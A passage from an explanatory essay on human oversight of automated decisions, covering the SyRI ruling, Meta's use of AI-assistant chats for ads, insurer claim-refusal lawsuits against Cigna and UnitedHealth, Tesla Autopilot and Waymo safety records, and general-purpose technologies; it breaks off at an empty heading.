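Human oversight may still work despite these failures. The EDPS recommends giving overseers enough time, training them on examples of the system's mistakes and protecting them from reprisals when they overrule it. It also suggests that when staff rely heavily on a decision-support system, organisations should treat the system as if it were acting by itself. Outside auditors should check how often people follow the system's advice and why. In Spain, an audit found that police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases, which could reflect well-founded trust or too little independent judgement.

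Some airport X-ray scanners insert fictional weapons into images of luggage and record whether the operator notices them. A benefits agency could similarly add known errors to its reviewers' cases to measure d directly. This would provide some of the evidence Green wants, and the EDPS also favours publishing the results of such tests. The remaining disagreement is mainly about who should approve a system before its first use.

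Democratic approval also has weaknesses. It takes time, and voters may support a system that mostly harms people they distrust, such as welfare claimants suspected of fraud. The Dutch parliament passed the law behind SyRI, a fraud detection system, and a court later found that the law violated human rights.

### SyRI and the limits of a human decision

Dutch authorities used SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, to search for possible benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. They could combine records on taxes, benefits, housing, education, debts and other matters, and apply a risk model to them. If the model flagged someone, analysts examined the result before passing a risk report to the participating authorities. Officials then decided whether to investigate, and no one lost benefits because of a report alone.

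In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague nevertheless held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law let the state link large amounts of personal data without enough transparency or safeguards. The government kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the people concerned could check how it worked. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

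The court did not decide whether SyRI's risk reports were automated decisions under Article 22. It didn't need to, because a report significantly affected the person's private life even if an official later decided to do nothing.

Suppose the authorities had linked the records of 10,000 residents and flagged 200, of whom 50 had committed fraud. Perfect reviewers would have cleared the other 150. But the state would also have combined and analysed the records of the 9,800 people it didn't flag. No official would have made a decision about them, so even perfect reviewers could not have protected their privacy.

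Privacy is lost when an organisation collects information about someone or infers something new from it. If software works out from a person's purchases that she is pregnant, the company knows this whether or not an employee later decides to use it. A reviewer might correct a wrong inference, but a correct one may reveal more. Protection therefore has to come before human review. The GDPR requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and to use no more data than those purposes require.

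The Hague ruling did not ban all data-linking, so a government might still justify a narrower system with clear limits and a method that outsiders can examine. Such a system could be reasonable, because fraud takes money from people who need it, and checking records may be less intrusive than sending inspectors to people's homes. But the government has to justify the linking itself, and promising that an official will make the final decision is not enough.

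### Advertising based on conversations with an AI assistant

Companies can also use personal data without making a decision anyone could sensibly review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. The change took effect that December. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups or advertisements for boots.

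An advertisement for boots is hardly a "similarly significant" decision, so Article 22 would not normally apply even where the GDPR does. Requiring human approval would further reduce the user's privacy, because an employee would have to read the conversation to check whether each advertisement fitted it. More accurate advertisements might also make some users more uncomfortable by revealing how much Meta had learned about them.

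One argument for Meta's policy is that advertising pays for a service that costs users nothing, and many of them may prefer relevant advertisements. They can also avoid the assistant. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, sexual orientation or political views to target advertisements. But it has to analyse a conversation to recognise that it concerns one of these topics, and a conversation about a harmless subject can reveal sensitive information. For example, a user who asks for a quiet flat near a certain hospital may reveal an illness without mentioning it.

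The commercial pressure comes from the value of what people tell an assistant. They may explain their plans and worries in far more detail than they would type into a search engine, and a company that earns money from advertising has a reason to encourage this. When Meta introduced the policy, it left out the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, probably in part because they have strict privacy laws. A rule that a company may use a conversation only to answer the user would protect people more directly than a reviewer could, especially if the company also had to delete the conversation afterwards.

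## Automated refusals by US health insurers

In many American states, a health insurer may refuse a claim on medical grounds only after one of its doctors has reviewed it. Patients are suing two of the largest insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, over systems that allegedly reduced this review to a formality. Both companies deny the allegations, and neither case has gone to trial. While the pressure on Anthropic came from a customer that could take its business elsewhere, a reviewer at an insurer may be under pressure from their own employer, through a monthly target or a long queue of claims.

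### How Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches

In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software compares each claim with a list Cigna drew up of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. If the treatment and the diagnosis match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director, who can sign refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

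Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months.

The doctors could overrule the software, but former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records, so they lacked the facts they needed to do so. Cigna also sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, a practice that encourages speed even if nobody is punished for being slow.

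Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It points out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they affected who paid and not whether the patient received care. That is a real difference from most of the UnitedHealth allegations, although a patient who has received an unexpected bill may avoid the next test.

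### How UnitedHealth uses nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a system called nH Predict for older people who need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The system compares each patient with earlier ones to estimate, among other things, how long they will stay in a nursing facility. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

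UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes what happens next. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients during their stay. On a review date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more time or refers the case to one of about 122 physicians. Only the physicians can refuse coverage, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

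But UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use the estimate to help set review dates. By the company's own account, then, the software influences when someone asks whether a patient still needs care. If it predicts 14 days for one patient and 25 for another with the same injury, the first may face a review, and possibly a refusal, well before the second, even though the physician never sees either estimate.

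The patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and pressured staff to follow it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT, based on internal documents, that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the software projected. The patients also allege in their complaint that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

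For a stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to every patient, it left practically no room for clinical judgement. If it applied to a coordinator's average, the coordinator could let one patient stay longer only by sending others home earlier than projected. Either way, a coordinator who needed to meet the goal would have a reason to refer a patient to a physician as the projected date approached.

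The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it stopped covering his care and that appeals followed, but denies wrongdoing.

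### What the courts have decided

The Cigna case produced the clearest judicial statement about nominal review. Under Cigna's plan documents, a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since the patients themselves alleged that doctors had used PxDx to refuse their claims. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading and held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

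This resembles the Amsterdam court's view of Uber's reviewers, but the Dutch court had weighed evidence, while Drozd had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true. He therefore did not find that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button. He also dismissed much of the case, because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the benefits they claimed, and Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not been used on three of the six patients. The other three could still claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and two of them could also sue under California's law on unfair business practices.

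The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (2025) likewise let only part of the UnitedHealth case continue. Federal Medicare law overrode most of the patients' claims. The remaining claims rest on statements in the company's coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The patients then asked for evidence about incentives. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about this care. The company must also hand over its projected savings and the records of its internal AI review board, but not the software's source code. These documents could show whether the 1% goal existed and what happened to staff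 who missed it, which would probably reveal more about the human check than the code would.

The same order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the patients' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, which could also have raised the rate. A higher refusal rate also doesn't show that the additional refusals were wrong. The figure seems to cover all care after a hospital stay, whereas the court accepted that naviHealth uses nH Predict only for nursing facilities, not for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care.

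Both cases are far from over. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the patients suing UnitedHealth until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected, and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In the Cigna case, both sides proposed a timetable under which arguments over the same question would last until March 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

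### Why wrong refusals can pay

An appeal gives the patient a second human check, but few patients use it. Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden was one who did. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a physician himself, and many patients would have given up and paid.

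ProPublica's reporting includes enough figures to estimate what such a policy is worth. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If 5% of the patients appealed, there would be 890 appeals. Suppose that 80% of them succeeded, which is roughly the rate among members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica reported. Cigna would then have to pay

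890 × 0.8 × $135 ≈ $96,000

It would keep the other $2.3 million, or 96% of the savings, even though four out of five appeals had shown the refusal to be wrong. More generally, if a is the share of refusals that patients appeal and r is the share of appeals that succeed, the insurer keeps

1 − a × r

of what it saved by refusing, before the cost of handling appeals. The formula doesn't depend on how many of the refusals were justified. If every one of them had been wrong, the insurer would keep just as much.

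| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeed | Savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PxDx, with Cigna's estimate of appeals and an assumed success rate | 5% | 80% | 96% |
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 90% |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | 20% | 80% | 84% |
| Allegation against UnitedHealth | 0.2% | 90% | 99.8% |

Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, reports the figures in the second and fourth rows. The last row is the least certain. Its 0.2% appeal rate matches the one Ali Rogin of PBS News Hour gave for 49 million refusals by insurers in 2021, but is far below the 12% for Medicare Advantage. The success rate also doesn't mean that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", as some headlines put it. Out of 10,000 refusals, patients would have appealed 20 and won 18, which reveals little about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are more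 likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because patients send records the first reviewer didn't have.

The cost of careful review used to protect patients with small claims. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for refusing a claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay. At an assumed $300 per review, refusing the 17,800 nerve tests this way would have cost $5.3 million and saved less than half of that. With PxDx, the doctors needed less than six hours to refuse them all, at 1.2 seconds each. Handling the appeals, again at $300 each, would have cost $267,000 and left Cigna about $2 million ahead.

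Some of this money goes first to employers rather than the insurer, because many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company like Cigna only to administer the plan. But an administrator that keeps costs down will find it easier to win and keep such clients.

### What automation can do for patients

Automation can also help patients. Cigna can pay a claim that matches its list without waiting for a nurse or doctor to review it. UnitedHealth says nH Predict helps coordinators arrange home care or order safety equipment before a patient leaves, and families that learn the likely date early have more time to prepare. Insurers also have good reason to refuse some claims, because unnecessary tests and treatment raise premiums and can harm patients. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed PxDx, therefore argues that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care.

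These benefits don't require automated refusals, though. If software wrongly approves a $200 test, the insurer loses $200 and can correct its list, but if it wrongly refuses the test, the patient has to notice the mistake and fight it. An insurer could let software approve claims by itself and give doctors enough time to examine the rest. It would have to pay for more doctors or accept more small claims it considers unnecessary, and premiums would rise somewhat. The higher premiums may be worth paying for a review that can change the result, but the people who pay them could reasonably disagree.

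### Laws that require a doctor's decision

California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. Under the act, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not software, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own limits on automated refusals in 2025.

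A rule that only specifies who makes the decision would add little, because California already had one. The patients suing Cigna rely on an older provision of the same statute, which required a competent licensed physician to make these refusals. Cigna had been using PxDx for more than a decade when ProPublica described it, and a former executive said the company's lawyers had approved the idea. UnitedHealth says a physician signs every refusal, so the process it describes would also satisfy such a rule. The rule would not apply to a target that influenced which patients the coordinators referred.

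SB 1120 is stronger than the older provision because it also regulates the basis for the decision. The reviewer has to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and the software may not rely solely on data about groups of other patients. A doctor who refuses 50 claims in ten seconds cannot have considered each patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't ban targets. A doctor with two minutes per case could glance at the file and accept the software's answer, and a regulator would have trouble proving that the doctor hadn't considered the file.

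The law also leaves out many patients. States generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, as the Minnesota ruling illustrates.

Still, a legal duty that names a human is useful. In both lawsuits, important surviving claims depend on documents in which the insurer promised that medical staff would decide. Without that promise, the patients might have had no case. A statutory duty would still apply if an insurer removed the promise from its documents.

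A law would change how reviewers behave only if it addressed their time and incentives. Regulators could ban targets tied to the software's estimates and require insurers to report how long each reviewer spends on a refusal. Cigna's scorecards suggest that insurers may already hold much of this information. Regulators could also have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. With a sample of 400, they could estimate the share of these refusals that were wrong to within about five percentage points, which they can't do from appeals.

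Another approach is to penalize insurers for wrong refusals. On the earlier assumptions, Cigna gained about $115 from each refused nerve test after appeals, and 4% of refusals ended in a successful appeal. A penalty of about $2,900 for each successful appeal would have cancelled the gain. But the penalty would also apply to refusals that looked right until the patient sent more information, so insurers might start approving treatment they had good reason to doubt.

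### Medicare's WISeR trial

The federal government is testing AI-assisted approval in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required doctors to get permission before treatment. Potter reports fewer than 400,000 such requests there in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. It covers a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Private technology companies use AI to help review the requests, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse.

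WISeR therefore has the same kind of human check as SB 1120, but it pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent. With a hypothetical share of 10%, a company would earn $1,000 by refusing a $10,000 procedure and nothing by approving it. Any share gives the company a financial incentive to refuse, and the clinician who decides works for that company.

Medicare has added some protection by adjusting the companies' pay based on the quality of their work and letting doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like. Resubmitting helps most when paperwork was missing, and less when a reviewer has misjudged the patient's condition. It also takes staff time, and some practices may stop offering a treatment rather than keep asking.

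Lower spending would not show that the trial works, because wrong refusals save money too. Medicare would also need to know how long patients waited, how many went without treatment, and how often independent doctors disagreed with refusals that nobody challenged. It could test the effect of the incentive directly by paying some companies a flat fee per review and comparing their refusals with those of companies that earn a share of the savings.

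## Driver assistance and driverless cars

Companies divide driving between people and machines in two different ways. When a Tesla driver switches on Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. Nobody sits at the wheel of a Waymo taxi. People decide where the taxis may go, and remote staff can help a car that meets something it can't interpret, but no one supervises its driving from second to second.

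### Drivers' duties at each level of automation

The engineering body SAE International sorts cars into six levels by how much of the driving the machine does:

| Level | The machine | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches constantly and intervenes |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
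| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Has no driving duty in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | Has no driving duty |

Autopilot is a Level 2 system and Waymo's taxis are Level 4. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), from a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, explains that Level 2 drivers remain as responsible as if the system were off. But their work changes from driving to watching, which Bainbridge found people do badly when little happens.

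A more reliable car can make its driver less attentive, which can cancel out the safety gain. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and its driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through. If an update cuts the errors to ten but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, one still gets through.

### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot after Teslas crashed at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The other 256 involved slippery roads or drivers who had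 switched off the automatic steering by accident. Driver misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the impact in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on drivers' reactions, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all.

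These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. For years the car measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and some owners got around this check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and switched its own steering off if they persisted, while rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining such a capable system with such weak checks on the driver.

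In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve Autopilot's warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but opened another into whether the remedy worked. The agency noted 20 crashes after the recall, but that number means little without the distance driven. Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for.

The investigation shows that human supervision failed in these crashes, but not how often it succeeds. Nobody counts the crashes that drivers prevent, so the share of the machine's errors that they catch is unknown. It is also unclear whether Teslas crash more or less often with Autopilot on. Tesla mainly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

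### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which had overridden the system's 45 mph limit and raised his speed to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but did not warn him about them or brake. It ran through the junction and hit the parked vehicle, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

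McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed. He could have seen the danger and had the power to prevent the crash. But Tesla had evidence that he supervised Autopilot poorly. In three months his car had suspended Autopilot 23 times because he was inattentive, including once on that drive. After a suspension he often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and turned Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

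In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury put the harm to Benavides's parents at $59 million and to Angulo at $70 million. Tesla owed its share of this plus $200 million in punitive damages:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom declined to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of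 the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million.

The case for Tesla is that McGee caused the crash by speeding, reaching for his phone and ignoring the road. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented it. The victims' lawyers said the Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard, and that the last could make cars brake for hazards that don't exist. It also warns that such verdicts will discourage companies from developing safety technology.

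These objections to judging a 2019 car by later standards are reasonable. But after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, federal accident investigators had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and monitor drivers better. Tesla also didn't need new technology to make a suspension last longer than a brief stop at the roadside. One of the victims' experts thought a longer suspension would have prevented this crash, but Tesla called that speculative. McGee might also have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, so the jury's decision to hold Tesla partly responsible seems more defensible than blaming only Tesla or only McGee.

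### Selling autonomy and demanding attention

Tesla told drivers in its manual to hold the wheel and be ready to act at once. But before McGee bought his car, the company had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

A car that seems to drive itself is easier to sell, while a warning that the driver must stay alert helps the company deny responsibility after a crash. A driver who believes the car can drive itself has less reason to obey the warning. NHTSA thought even the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much, and noted that Tesla's rivals generally preferred words such as "assist".

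The evidence that marketing misled McGee himself is weaker. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase, and there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial. But he believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Most people therefore understood the system, but 7% of the two million recalled cars would be about 140,000 cars.

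Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented its product, but the company's public statements still mattered at trial as grounds for punitive damages, the defence law firm WSHB explains. A separate California case concerned a Tesla that hit a fire engine in 2023, killing the driver. A judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a fraud claim proceed. Tesla settled the case in September 2026 before a jury could hear it, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Such settlements compensate victims but produce fewer public findings about how the system failed.

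### The Tempe death and the moral crumple zone

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. The safety driver, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, which reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

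The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Unlike in a responsibility gap, people do hold someone to account, but that person gets more blame than their control over the system justifies.

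The Tempe driver only partly fits the description. Someone who can see the road and reach the brake has real control, and choosing to watch a show is worse than losing concentration. But Uber chose the software, the route and the working conditions, and it could have expected attention to fade during long periods of watching a machine that usually worked. The driver's fault doesn't excuse the company for relying on one person's unbroken attention.

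The law of negligence can apply to both. American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose inattentive supervision gives each test car a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a death, and a court values that loss at $10 million. The expected loss is $10,000 per car each year. A camera that alerted drivers when they looked away and prevented half of these deaths would reduce that loss by $5,000. If the camera cost $500 a year, a company that left it out would be negligent. A driver can switch off a show with almost no effort, but few people could watch the road for a whole shift without a lapse. A court could therefore blame the driver for watching the show and the company for requiring such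 sustained attention.

Real cases are harder because nobody knows these numbers in advance. Htin warns that courts may then reason backwards from the accident and assume someone was careless. He proposes requiring organisations that use AI to design the supervisor's job around human abilities and train people for failures. If the AI caused harm that nobody could explain, the law would presume its developer negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised safety standard. This would shift some of the blame away from the person closest to the accident, though a company could still formally meet a standard while giving its supervisors an impossible task.

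The Benavides jury reached a similar result without a new rule. It put most of the blame on the driver but still made Tesla pay damages. The victims were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise the system. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on Tesla.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, the difference is between about 182 such crashes and 1,023. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less common.

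Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of the distance people drive, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be lower, by 74%.

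Other limitations are harder to correct. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and the cities it covers get little snow. The human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. That average is the right standard for judging whether Waymo makes today's roads safer, but beating it doesn't show that the taxis drive better than a sober, attentive person. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

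A company that wants to expand has an interest in such figures, so independent work matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, counted crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)).

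Both analyses find a large advantage for Waymo overall, but they disagree about individual cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute estimated 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Waymo's analysis, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of the three, at 90%. The institute also counted crashes without injuries, which may explain part of the difference. But Waymo's estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so its San Francisco result depends heavily on how it makes that estimate.

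The evidence shows that a car can drive without a human continuously checking it and still have fewer crashes than human drivers do. It does not prove that Waymo's cars are safer than supervised Teslas, because the cars use different technology on different roads and Tesla lacks comparable crash data.

### California's freeway order

Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways, where its cars had safety incidents in 2026. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of its taxis entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, on Interstate 280, a taxi tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety.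 Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company's corrections had not solved the problem. A low overall crash rate can hide a specific weakness. Because road workers are a small part of traffic, driverless cars could regularly endanger them and still crash far less often than human drivers do. Cars that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes, while one human driver's misreading of a row of cones doesn't spread to thousands of others. But one good correction can also reach the whole fleet.

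The order shows that overall control can work without anyone watching each car. Regulators had the power to stop the service, and they could learn the facts because the errors happened on public roads. Unlike a Level 2 driver, they did not have to react within seconds. But they acted only after repeated incidents, so the people working behind the cones bore the risk until then. The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists on board, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). This restores human supervision while the machine is unreliable.

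### Measurable outcomes and a limited area

Waymo's record suggests that removing continuous human control can reduce harm from errors if people can measure the outcomes and limit where the machine operates. Almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and serious ones leave injuries, damage and police reports. Waymo can open one city at a time, and a regulator can close freeways to driverless cars while still allowing them on ordinary streets.

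War usually lacks both features. The Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed in Gaza, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the Minab strike almost eight months later. Conditions also change as people flee, phones pass to new users and opponents try to deceive the machine. A machine's good record in one month may therefore be weak evidence of how it will perform in the next.

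Police could limit a face search to a small database and a few serious crimes, as Detroit's restrictions partly do. But agencies often search much larger databases, and their mistakes are hard to count. A wrongful arrest may become known only if the person can prove where they were, and when a crime goes unsolved, police can't tell whom the software missed.

A health insurer can restrict its software to certain treatments and diagnoses, much as Waymo restricts its cars to certain areas. But insurers lack a reliable measure of the software's mistakes, because few patients appeal and doctors may disagree about what care was necessary. Their incentives also differ from Waymo's, since Waymo can lose passengers and its permit and have to pay compensation after a crash, while an insurer may keep most of the money it saves by wrongly refusing a claim.

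## Comparison with steam, electricity, computers and the internet

Some older technologies had the same advantages that make driverless taxis easier to control, while others caused harm that was hard to see or contain. Their history gives a rough idea of how long such harms take to reduce and which of AI's risks are new.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists class steam power, electricity and computers as general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, define these by three features: many industries use them, they can keep improving, and progress in them makes research in other industries more productive. For example, better computer chips let engineers design better medical scanners.

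To count as general-purpose, a technology must have many different uses as well as being common. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, give the example of the screw, which much of the economy uses but only to fasten things together. A computer, by contrast, can store records, do calculations and play films.

The need for other inventions also explains why these technologies take so long to raise productivity. A factory that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the production line. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics until almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

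AI fits the definition well. Armies, police forces, insurers and carmakers all use it, it is improving quickly, and it speeds up research in other fields. But the word covers very different tools. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) refer to their earlier list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Cigna's PxDx, as ProPublica described it, compares claims with a list. Some of the harm people attribute to AI therefore comes from ordinary computing and would continue even if AI stopped improving.

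### Steamboat boilers and two safety laws

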